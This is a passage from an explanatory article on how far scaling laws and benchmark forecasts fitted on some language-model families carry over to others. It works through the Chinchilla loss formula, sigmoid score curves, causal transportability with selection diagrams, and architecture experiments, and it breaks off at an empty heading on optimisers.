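# When scaling relations fitted on some model families transfer to others

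## Scaling relations, model families and what it means for a fit to carry over

A scaling relation, mostly called a "scaling law" in the literature, is a fitted formula that predicts a measured property of an AI model from the model's size, the amount of its training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers fit such formulas on small models to plan a large one, because they can usually afford to train the large one only once. Outside researchers and regulators use them to estimate what a model will be able to do before anyone has tested it. Most of the data come from a limited number of models whose details are public, but the model of interest is often built by another company in a different way. A formula can therefore fit the models it came from very well and still make poor predictions for the model of interest.

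### The quantities

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimiser adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability assigned to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of e⁻², about 13.5%.

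N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. For transformers, the usual kind of network, C ≈ 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to compute the prediction and about four more to compute the adjustments. DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs for that run.

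Studies can define these symbols differently, so anyone applying a formula from one study to another needs to check the definitions. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that one of the two founding studies excluded the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors, from both N and C, while the other included them.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for a user, so forecasters also predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. These scores can depend on which version of a model is tested. A base model has only been pre-trained, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further (post-training) to follow requests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models of equal pre-training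 compute. The base models scored close to the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but substantially lower on hard mathematics problems and instruction-following. A curve fitted on base models may therefore predict the scores of post-trained models well on one benchmark and poorly on another. C normally counts only pre-training compute, so a base model and every model tuned from it have the same value of C.

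### The two standard formulas

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the loss formula that much later work has adopted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow; with α = 0.35, doubling N cuts the first term by about a fifth. A and B scale the two terms. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses the same five parameters but fits them to the best run for each pair of N and D after a search over training settings, so its curve describes the loss under well-tuned settings.

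The original numbers were off because the team had let its optimiser stop too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, including a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on only 300 billion tokens, gets about 2.00, with a smaller size penalty (0.050) but a much larger data penalty (0.132).

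Benchmark scores need another curve, because they run from a floor, the score for guessing, up to a ceiling. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute:

S(C) = s + h·σ(a + b·log₁₀C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here s is the floor (0.25 for questions with four options), h is the distance from floor to ceiling, b is the steepness per tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the curve's position, with the halfway point at log₁₀C = −a/b. Zhang and colleagues use different symbols and fit this curve to the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores, not their average. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) writes the curve in terms of error rates, with a separate a and b for each family and benchmark.

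The sigmoid has its own exponent and coefficient. If p = (S − s)/h is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that a model has covered, then p/(1 − p) = e^a · C^(b/ln 10), a power law in compute where b sets the exponent and a sets the coefficient. The sigmoid doesn't account for how a developer divided the compute between N and D. It therefore predicts nearly the same score for Gopher and Chinchilla, although Hoffmann and colleagues found Chinchilla clearly better across a large range of tasks.

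### Families, and two kinds of forecast

A model family is a set of models that share the central parts of their training recipe and differ mainly in scale, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) is stricter and lets only the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D vary, with width and depth following from N. Published families do not always meet either definition. The Pythia family has two versions of its 6.9-billion-parameter model because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and Choshen and colleagues report that the two differ in loss by 40%.

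Forecasting a larger model of the same family means extending one curve beyond the data, while forecasting a model of another family means moving to a different curve and usually extending that one beyond the data too. Forecasts within a family have a much better record. König and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which accurately predicted its 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several studies in which predictions failed once the training recipe changed. In either case, the only way to confirm a forecast is to train or test a model at the target scale and compare.

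### Four things "carries over" can mean

Suppose one or more source families have supplied the data for a fit, and a forecaster wants to apply it to a target family.

The weakest claim is that the form carries over, meaning that the same formula fits the target family once every parameter is re-estimated there. The loss formula has five parameters, so this takes at least five training runs of the target family, and in practice many more. The forecaster has learned only which formula to fit.

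A stronger claim is that the exponents carry over as well. With α and β taken from the source families, the loss formula is linear in E, A and B, so three well-spread runs can determine them. For a benchmark curve with a known floor, height and steepness, a single test result determines the remaining parameter, a. A result like this from a small or early model of the target family is called an anchor measurement.

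Liu and Gore (2026) argue for this claim in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attributing the exponents to generic features of transformers. On their account, loss falls with the one-third power of training time because of the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and it falls inversely with width and with depth for separate reasons. At the best ratio of width to depth, these two effects combine so that loss falls with the one-third power of N. Data and architecture then change only the coefficients. The formula fits the losses of Pythia, Chinchilla and a separately designed family called Farseer. But the main fits fix the exponents in advance, so they show that one-third is compatible with the data but don't rule out other values. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis and describe the mainstream view as the opposite, that the exponents reflect how often different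 patterns occur in the training data and so should change when the data do.

Choshen and colleagues fitted the loss formula to more than 40 families and found that all five parameters differed between families, often dramatically. These differences suggest that families don't share exponents, but some of the spread is probably estimation error, because a change in an exponent can be offset by a change in its coefficient. At 10¹¹ tokens, raising β by 0.02 leaves the data penalty unchanged if B rises by 66%. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the standard error of β is 0.02 and the standard error of B is 62% of its value.

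That looseness also makes it hard to test the next claim, that the coefficients carry over. If they did, the same curve would fit both the source and target families, and the forecaster would not need to measure the target.

The strongest claim is that a particular model's predicted loss or score falls within a stated tolerance of the measured one. Even when the formula's fitted parameters are equal for both families, N and D must be counted the same way, and loss must be measured on the same text with the same tokenization, or the benchmark run with the same prompts and scoring. The formula must also still hold at the target's scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicted worse the further the held-out models were above the fitted ones in compute.

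However, a forecast can be close even when the parameters behind it are wrong. The original and corrected Chinchilla fits differ fivefold in B (411 against 2,085), yet they predict losses of 1.92 and 1.97 for Chinchilla itself, less than 3% apart. The gap looks this small partly because it is divided by the whole loss, most of which is E. As a share of the loss that more scale could still remove, it is about a third.

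Choshen and colleagues used this slack by taking A and α from an earlier study, estimating the remaining parameters from smaller models of each target family, and predicting the family's largest model. For OLMo, an open family, they predicted the 7-billion-parameter model from checkpoints of a 1-billion one with an error below 1%. For OPT, a family from Meta, the same borrowed values gave an error at 175 billion parameters of 37% when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion, and 15% when it had 30 billion. They regard about 4% as the lowest error one can expect, since repeated runs of the same recipe vary by up to 3.5%, and 20% as the highest error at which a prediction is still useful.

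### An invented example

In an invented example, two model families, P and Q, take a test with four options per question. Both follow the sigmoid with floor 0.25, height 0.75 and steepness b = 2. Their curves differ only in position, with P reaching its halfway point at 10²³ FLOPs and Q at 10²⁴. Q therefore needs ten times as much compute as P for any given score, which researchers call a difference in family efficiency.

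| Training compute (FLOPs) | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 34% | 26% |
| 10²³ | 62.5% | 34% |
| 10²⁴ | 91% | 62.5% |
| 10²⁵ | 99% | 91% |

In this example, the form and exponent carry over exactly, but the coefficient does not. A forecaster who assumes that it does will predict 91% for Q at 10²⁴, but the actual figure is 62.5%. The gap is modest near the floor and the ceiling and largest, at 35 points, halfway between 10²³ and 10²⁴. Two families can therefore perform similarly in small models and in very large ones, and differ most in the range where a capability is emerging.

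One anchor measurement corrects the forecast if the score is clearly above guessing. Q's score of 34% at 10²³ fixes a and gives the right forecast at 10²⁴. Its score of 26% at 10²² is barely above guessing, and with 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.4 points. If that score were one standard error too high, the forecast at 10²⁴ would rise from 62.5% to 76%. If it were one standard error too low, it would fall below the guessing floor and give no forecast.

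### What changes between families, and why forecasters cross the gap anyway

A forecast may cross a change of architecture, of data regime or of developer, and often crosses all of them together.

A model's architecture can change what the symbols in a scaling relation refer to. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N could mean all of them or only the active ones. T5-Pile was the clear exception in Choshen and colleagues' borrowing exercise. It has a separate encoder and decoder, while most of the other families have a single stack.

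The data regime covers which text a developer collects, how strictly they filter it and how often they repeat it. Changing it can break both the loss curve and the link between loss and score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted a separate loss-to-accuracy curve for each dataset, because the curves differed significantly between data pools and filtering rates. Some data changes may have predictable effects. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that a relation still holds after any transformation of the data that preserves information, and that it shifts predictably when information is lost. Its tests include predictions for models of electronic health records based on fits to general text, and it reports recovering data exponents to within 3%.

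A change of developer combines several mechanisms, including differences in tokenisation, optimiser, tuning effort, post-training and how tests are run. Some differences between developers affect scores directly. König and colleagues point to evidence that newer data mixes increasingly resemble benchmark tasks, which raises scores at a given compute regardless of the developer's other choices.

People make these forecasts regardless, because the target family rarely offers enough data for its own fit. Ruan and colleagues note that open families typically come in three to five sizes, while the loss formula has five free parameters. Developers of closed models publish even less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. Open releases also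 leave out information about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

Even C is uncertain for the leading models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported training compute for any of them, and no outside estimate for almost all of those from the past year. Where outside estimates exist, they can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. On the invented curves above, an error of that size could move a forecast of 62.5% as low as 29% or as high as 96%, even if the curve carries over.

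## Writing down what must stay the same between the families

A forecast for another model family can miss because the curve changed, because the compute figure was wrong, or because the forecaster never specified what was being forecast. For example, "70% on MMLU at 10²⁵ FLOPs" (MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects) could refer to a base model or a tuned one, to a typical training run or the best of several, and to any of several ways of presenting the questions. The scaling analysis in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used a reformulated MMLU throughout because the standard format, in which the model picks a letter from A to D, gave inconsistent patterns across model sizes. A curve fitted to scores on the reformulated test does not forecast scores on the standard one.

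### Naming the quantity

Statisticians call the exact quantity that would answer a question the estimand. In *Position*, a paper about research into the internals of language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. They also ask whether the estimand is identifiable, meaning roughly that the available evidence leaves only one possible answer. To define the estimand for a forecast across families, researchers have to specify the property, the target family and the scale, and whether the question is predictive or causal.

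Predicting what a model will score requires P*(y | c), the distribution of the score Y among target-family models with training compute c, where the asterisk marks the target. What more compute would do is a causal question, and answering it requires P*(y | do(c)), the distribution of scores if someone set the compute to c and left the rest of the recipe alone. The do(·) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks questions on a ladder with correlations at the bottom and interventions above them. Joshi and colleagues stress that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next.

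The answers differ when something that led the developer to choose c also affects the score. For example, a developer whose small runs look promising may buy more compute for the big one, so models with more compute score well partly because developers give more compute to better recipes. This doesn't undermine predictions for a model whose compute is already known, provided the target's developer chooses compute in the same way as the others did. But it is a problem for anyone asking whether ten times the compute is worth buying, or whether a legal cap on compute would hold back a dangerous capability. A cap changes how developers choose compute, so the old correlation may no longer hold.

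### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues treat all such research as causal inference. A training recipe ψ covers every controllable part of training, from architecture and data to random seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, and its effect on an outcome y is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E averages over the remaining randomness. For a forecaster, a might be a tenfold increase in compute, y a benchmark score and ψ the target family's recipe. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model many times with and without the change, so every practical study approximates this experiment. König and colleagues sort the ways the approximation can fail into four types.

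Statistical validity is about whether an estimate, given its sample size and noise, would hold up with many more runs. With three to five models per family, it often would not.

Internal validity concerns whether an association is causal. Establishing it from data on public models requires three assumptions. Models that received different treatments must not differ systematically in other ways (exchangeability). Every treatment value of interest must occur in the data (positivity). The treatment of one model must not alter the outcomes of another, which is doubtful when developers train models on each other's outputs. König and colleagues point out that exchangeability cannot be tested with observational data alone.

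External validity requires the effect to be the same for the recipe under study, ψ′, and the recipe of interest, ψ: τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ). Construct validity requires that using a stand-in for the treatment or the outcome does not change the question being answered. The paper's example of a failure comes from privacy research. Researchers fine-tune a finished model on some documents for several passes to learn how much it would memorise from a single pass of pre-training. The extra passes increase memorisation, so these studies tend to overestimate leakage from pre-training.

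External validity here is a property of an effect, such as the gain in score from added compute, and an effect can carry over between families even when the score itself does not. Suppose the curves of two invented families, P and Q, lie a factor of ten apart in compute. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOPs adds about 29 points to both scores, although P starts and ends higher. The next tenfold increase adds about 8 points for P and 29 for Q, so the effect does not carry over in that range.

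Pooling many families makes the estimate more precise, but it estimates an average effect over their recipes. That average is right for the target family only if the effect is the same in every family or the target's effect happens to equal the average. Estimating a separate effect for each family avoids this problem but requires more data per family, and that data is scarce.

Requiring the effects to be equal is also stricter than a forecaster needs, because it rules out even differences between the families that the forecaster knows how to correct for. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on generalisation consists mostly of threats to validity and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They allow the effect to differ and ask whether one can still compute it for the target.

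### A graph of where the families may differ

The theory starts from structural causal models. Such a model contains observed variables, background variables with some probability distribution, and one function per observed variable that fixes its value from its causes. A small model for benchmark forecasts is

C = f_C(U_C)

S = f_S(C, U_S)

Y = f_Y(C, S, U_Y)

C is training compute and Y is the score on a test. S stood for the score in the sigmoid formula, but here it stands for the capability behind the score, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The background variable U_S includes everything else that affects capability, such as data, architecture and the random seed. Setting the compute, written do(c), replaces the first function with the constant c and leaves the other two unchanged. The graph has the arrows C → S, S → Y and C → Y, each pointing from a cause to its effect.

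A selection diagram is this graph with extra nodes, which Pearl and Bareinboim draw as squares. A square points at each variable whose function or background distribution might differ between source and target. The two families must have the same arrows, but the functions behind them may differ in any way.

A forecaster who leaves the square off a variable is claiming that the variable is produced in the same way in both families. Leaving it off Y, for example, means claiming this about how compute and capability produce scores. A forecaster who is unwilling to make any such claim can put a square on every variable, but then nothing carries over and they have to study the target from scratch.

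Pearl and Bareinboim then define transportability. The forecaster has observational and experimental data from the source, but only observational data from the target. The relation P*(y | do(c)) is transportable if these data determine it uniquely in every pair of models that fits the diagram. If two such pairs imply the same data but different versions of P*(y | do(c)), the forecaster cannot find out which version is correct by collecting more data of the same kinds.

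### From compute to capability to score

Suppose the families differ only in how compute produces capability, so the diagram has a single square, pointing at S. Pearl and Bareinboim work through the same structure with a drug, a biomarker such as cholesterol, and a disease that is difficult or expensive to measure routinely. The new population responds differently to the drug, but the biomarker affects the disease as before. In terms of compute, capability and score, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, derive the answer in three steps:

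P*(y | do(c)) = Σₛ P*(y | do(c), s) · P*(s | do(c))

= Σₛ P*(y | do(c), s) · P*(s | c)

= Σₛ P(y | do(c), s) · P*(s | c)

The first line splits the score by capability level and is always true. The second replaces do(c) with c, which is valid if compute and capability have no hidden common cause in the target family. The third drops an asterisk, which brings in the source family's data. This step is valid if, among models with the same compute and capability, the score does not depend on the family.

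That last condition requires both that Y has no square and that capability and score have no hidden common cause. Suppose unrecorded tuning effort raises both capability and score. In a less efficient target family, the models that reach a given capability will tend to be the heavily tuned ones, so they will score higher than source models of equal capability. A hidden common cause of compute and score is not a problem as long as the source results come from experiments where the researchers set the compute themselves.

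The formula also determines which measurements the forecaster needs. From the source family, the forecaster needs both capability and score for runs at compute c, and these runs must cover every capability level that the target reaches. From the target family, the forecaster needs only the capability of models at compute c, not their score. The method is therefore useful when capability is easy to measure and the score is hard to measure, as with a test that takes human experts weeks to run.

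If the target's score at c is already known and compute is unconfounded, then P*(y | do(c)) = P*(y | c), and the source family adds at most some precision. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) raises this as a general objection to recent strategies in econometrics, which require so much knowledge of the target population that one could identify the effect from the target alone. Khosrowi calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. The transport formula avoids it only if S is easier to measure in the target than Y.

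### When developers choose compute by results

Developers can easily violate the condition in the second line. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that labs choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are, for instance in smaller experiments. Whitfill adds a hidden quality term ε to the loss formula. Leaving aside the trend over time, the data penalty becomes B/(e^ε · D)^β. If labs with better algorithms also use more data, a fit that ignores ε overestimates β, because it counts the effect of better algorithms as an effect of data. If labs use less data because their algorithms are good, the fit underestimates β. Whitfill finds either direction plausible.

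Experiments with fixed algorithms gave a β of about 0.37, while a 2024 observational study by Ho and colleagues, which fitted existing models from different years, found about 0.04. Doubling the data cuts the data penalty by 23% with the first value and by 3% with the second. Whitfill's first-pass reading is that the observational study overstates the yearly rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold.

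Selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. In Whitfill's simplified model, where only data matters, a lab with twice the data of a rival in the same year would have to use it about 54% as efficiently, which would cancel nearly all of its advantage. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill accepts that the two studies could differ for many reasons. Milder selection can still distort the estimate, however. In Whitfill's simulations with a true progress rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden quality and data size gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. These estimates depend on how much hidden quality varies between labs, which Whitfill had to assume.

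A developer can remove the problem for its own family by training a set of models at compute levels fixed in advance. This gives P*(s | do(c)) directly, so the second step of the derivation is unnecessary. An outside forecaster who has only the published models can't do this. Release date may be another common cause, since later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes.

### The formula with numbers

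The following figures are invented. A source family and a target family each have many runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs, and Y is whether a model passes an expensive test.

| Capability | Pass rate in the source | Share of source runs | Share of target runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 60% | 20% |

In the source family, 0.1 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 61% of runs pass. Someone who copies this figure to the target will forecast 61% there too. The transport formula keeps the source's pass rates but weights them by the target's shares, which gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 36%. The 25-point difference is entirely due to the target gaining less capability from the same compute.

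Real families rarely have more than one model at a given amount of compute. A single capability level then has a 100% share, and the forecast is the source's pass rate at that level. If the one target model has medium capability, the forecast is 40%. This is simple, but the forecaster can't learn from it how much results would vary between runs of the same recipe.

### When one family has trained for the test

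Suppose the target's developer trained on material resembling the test, so that its models pass more often than source models of equal capability, at 30% for low capability, 60% for medium and 90% for high. The true pass rate is then 54%, but the formula still gives 36%. The forecaster can't detect the error from the available data, because the source's results and the target's capability measurements are the same as before. They would also be the same if the target's models were unusually bad at this kind of test, passing 5%, 20% and 50% of the time, which would make the true pass rate 20%. The diagram therefore needs a second square, on Y, and with that square the forecaster needs scores from the target to compute the answer.

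The separate loss-to-accuracy curves in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* are experimental evidence for this second square. They come from more than 500 models trained on 11 datasets, with training compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. If S is the loss, the choice of data alone changed how S maps to Y.

One could try to remove the square by giving all the models the same extra training on task-related material before the test. König and colleagues discuss a study that did this and warn that it changes the estimand from what pre-training did for capability to how readily a model adapts to the test.

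Measuring a few target scores solves the problem if compute is unconfounded, but target scores are not enough if compute and score have a hidden common cause. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with two toy models in which compute is either high or low and always matches a hidden coin toss when developers choose it themselves. In both toy models, a model in the source family passes only if compute and coin differ. In the target family, the first toy model reverses that rule, and the second lets every model pass.

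The two toy models predict the same results for everything a forecaster could observe. In both, source models all fail when developers choose the compute, half of them pass when an experimenter chooses it, and target models all pass when developers choose it. But if an experimenter gave high compute to every target model, half would pass under the first toy model and all would pass under the second. Only an experiment on the target family could show which is right. For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that returns a transport formula whenever one exists and otherwise returns the part of the diagram that prevents it.

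### Settling for a range

A forecaster who cannot rule out a square on Y may still be able to give a range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines a relation as partially transportable if the diagram and the source experiments confine it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. In the pass-rate example, a square on Y with no further assumption allows any forecast from 0 to 100%. If the forecaster can defend the claim that the target's pass rates lie within 10 points of the source's at equal capability, the forecast becomes 26% to 46%. If test-like training material can only raise pass rates, the forecast is at least 36%.

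Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, develop this idea of limiting how far a mechanism may shift. Their method takes a trusted model of the source, considers all targets within a chosen radius of it, and returns an interval that holds for all of them, even without target data. In their tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the radius was large enough to cover the real shift. A forecaster using this method for AI models would have to justify the radius before anyone had tested the target, and a radius that is too small gives a narrow interval that misses the true value.

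Enough results from the target make such ranges unnecessary. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies a prediction problem with hidden confounding in which source data alone give a non-trivial guarantee. Past a certain number of target data points, a predictor trained only on the target does strictly better, and the source information is no longer useful. A family with four published models is unlikely to have enough data points to reach that threshold.

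### Combining several source families

When there are several source families, a forecaster can split the target relation into parts and take each part from a source that shares the relevant mechanism with the target. Pearl (2012) proposes this in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* as an alternative to standard meta-analysis, which he describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". For example, a family that shares the target's recipe up to the end of pre-training but has no results on the expensive test could supply the link from compute to capability. Another family with a different recipe that does have those results could supply the link from capability to score. This requires a selection diagram for each source, and each diagram has to be right about the part that the forecaster takes from that source.

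### Capability is not directly visible

So far S has been treated as known, but nobody observes capability directly. Forecasters use scores on other benchmarks as indications of S, and commonly combine several of them into a fitted capability space. Pearl and Bareinboim show why this matters with the example of a treatment whose effect depends on age, in a study that recorded language skills but not age. If people in the second city have different language skills, they may differ in age, or they may only learn languages at a different age. The forecaster has to adjust the effect in the first case but not the second, even though the recorded data can be identical in both.

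Low benchmark scores in a target family are ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example, 40% of the target's runs were in the low category. If those categories came from a low-compute benchmark, the right forecast depends on why the scores were low. If the models have low capability, it is 36%. If they are just unfamiliar with the benchmark's answer format, and the higher-compute test uses another format, their capability may match the source's, in which case the right forecast is 61%. A selection diagram can represent either explanation, with a square on capability or on the benchmark reading, but the benchmark scores do not show which one to draw.

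Training on test-like material can therefore make a forecast too high or too low. If it raises scores only on the benchmark used to make the forecast, the forecaster overestimates capability and predicts too high a pass rate. If it raises scores only on the test being forecast, the predicted pass rate is too low.

### Where the diagram comes from

Pearl and Bareinboim say that their method assumes the analyst already knows, at least qualitatively, where the populations may differ. They argue that any causal analysis of observational data needs similar knowledge, and that an explicit diagram at least gives critics something to dispute. That is a fair defence, but the knowledge is especially hard to get here, because whether to put a square on Y depends on what a developer put into its training data, and developers rarely publish this.

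Some researchers have tried to do without the graph. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2026) combines a randomised trial in one population with health records from another. It looks for a set of background variables z for which the two sources agree, meaning that P(y | do(x), z) in the trial equals P*(y | x, z) in the records. Agreement suggests that z accounts for both confounding and the differences between the populations, unless the two biases happen to cancel.

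The method performed well on simulated and semi-synthetic data, but it doesn't fit this problem. It requires measuring the outcome in the target, which the forecaster hoped to avoid. It also covers only variables that precede the treatment, which excludes capability because capability is a result of compute. Finally, there are far fewer model families than patients.

### Scales that no source model has reached

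Even a correct diagram doesn't justify extrapolating beyond the source's compute range. The transport formula uses P(y | do(c), s), the distribution of the source's scores at compute c and capability s. If no source model has that compute, the data can't provide this term. The theory makes no assumption about the shape of the functions, so results at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs don't constrain scores at 10²⁵.

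Forecasters can stretch the range by making a further assumption. If compute affects the score only through capability, the arrow from C to Y disappears and the formula becomes

P*(y | do(c)) = Σₛ P(y | s) · P*(s | c)

Source models of any size are now useful if they reach the right capability. For example, results from an efficient family at 10²⁴ FLOPs can inform a forecast for a less efficient family at 10²⁵. This works only until the target becomes more capable than every source model.

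Suppose that 10% of the target's runs have low capability, 20% medium, 30% high and 40% very high, a level absent from the source family. The first three groups contribute 33 percentage points to the pass rate. The fourth could contribute anything from 0 to 40, so the forecast is 33% to 73%. If the pass rate never falls as capability rises, the very capable runs pass at least 80% of the time and the range narrows to 65% to 73%. Pearl and Bareinboim allow for extra assumptions like this one, which can justify transfers that the diagram alone does not. A fitted sigmoid gives a single value, but only because its shape is assumed. König and colleagues note that some behaviours appear only above a threshold, and for those, models below the threshold provide no information about what happens above it.

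The other factor, P*(s | c), raises the same difficulty when the target model does not exist yet. The forecaster has to estimate that model's capability by taking an anchor measurement on a smaller model and extending it upwards along a curve. This assumes that the curve's form and exponent hold at the new scale, and a selection diagram offers no way to check either.

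## Checking the assumptions against controlled training experiments

Training experiments can test whether a curve's form and exponents hold, at least at small scale. Researchers change one part of the recipe, train models of several sizes, refit the relation and see which parameters differ. Forecasters usually can't do this for a closed family. But if, for example, the exponents don't change whenever someone switches the optimiser in an open recipe, it is more reasonable to assume they don't change when the developer of a closed family switches it.

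### A change of architecture

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on the same data with the same optimiser settings. The first is a transformer, whose attention layers let each token draw directly on earlier ones. The second is a recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The third is a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss after five amounts of data, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

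They first let all five parameters of the loss formula vary, which gave these exponents:

| Architecture | α (model size) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 |

The curves account for at least 99.8% of the variation in loss, but the confidence intervals of the individual parameters are wide and largely overlap. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the exponents are statistically indistinguishable, which is weaker than showing that they are equal, and the test was not very sensitive. All five losses for a given size come from a single training run, so the 35 results per architecture carry less information than 35 separate runs would.

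To compare the architectures more precisely, the team fixed α and β at 0.22, the mean of the free estimates, for every architecture and refitted only E, A and B. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). The differences in E and A were inconclusive. If the exponents are the same, the hybrid's main advantage is that it learns more from each token. The team also had a theoretical reason to expect this pattern, arguing that a network able to express more kinds of computation can learn a larger share of the tasks implicit in text, which lowers B without changing the exponents.

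### What a lower coefficient saves

To turn a gap in B into a saving in data, fix a target loss L* and a model size N. The data penalty that the target still allows is g = L* − E − A/N^α. Setting B/D^β equal to g gives the number of tokens needed:

D = (B/g)^(1/β)

If two families share E, A, α and β, they also share g, which cancels when one divides one family's token count by the other's:

D₁/D₂ = (B₁/B₂)^(1/β)

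The fraction of tokens saved is then the same at every target loss and model size. With β = 0.3 and B₁/B₂ = 0.9, the ratio of tokens required is 0.9^3.33 ≈ 0.70, so a 10% lower coefficient means about 30% fewer tokens. Merrill and colleagues include the power 1/β when they calculate savings, but they also remark in passing that cutting a coefficient by some factor cuts the required resource by the same factor, which would be true only if the exponent were 1.

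With different exponents, equating the two data penalties gives

D₁/D₂ = (B₁/B₂)^(1/β₁) · D₂^(β₂/β₁ − 1)

and the saving now depends on D₂. Suppose that family 1 needs 30% fewer tokens than family 2 when family 2 uses 10¹¹, and that β₂ is 0.30. If β₁ is 0.31, the saving grows to 35% at 10¹² tokens and 40% at 10¹³. If β₁ is 0.29, it shrinks to 24% and then 18%. A difference of 0.01 in an exponent is far too small for most of these experiments to detect, but over two orders of magnitude it moves the saving by about ten points.

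For the hybrid, the fixed-exponent fit implies a ratio of (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 0.56, or about 44% fewer tokens, if one ignores the inconclusive differences in E and A. The power 1/0.22 magnifies the uncertainty in B. Pairing the closest ends of the two intervals for B gives a reduction of 8%, and pairing the farthest ends gives 66%. These pairings exaggerate the likely error, but they show that the estimated reduction is imprecise.

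Merrill and colleagues also project that the transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. They base these projections on the free fits, so the increase in the ratio comes from differences between fitted parameters that they could not individually distinguish from noise. At 10²² FLOPs, the free fits predict losses of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference, −0.14 to +0.06, includes zero.

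The projections were reasonably accurate for larger models. The 7-billion-parameter transformer and hybrid each came within 0.28% of the predicted loss. For a 32-billion-parameter transformer, the error was 1.69%, or about 0.03, which is as large as the measured gap between the two architectures at 7 billion. In the 7-billion runs, the hybrid reached the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. However, each prediction came from a fit to smaller models of the same architecture, so none of them tested transfer between architectures. A forecaster with only the transformer's curve would have needed results from the hybrid to learn the hybrid's value of B.

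### A change of optimiser

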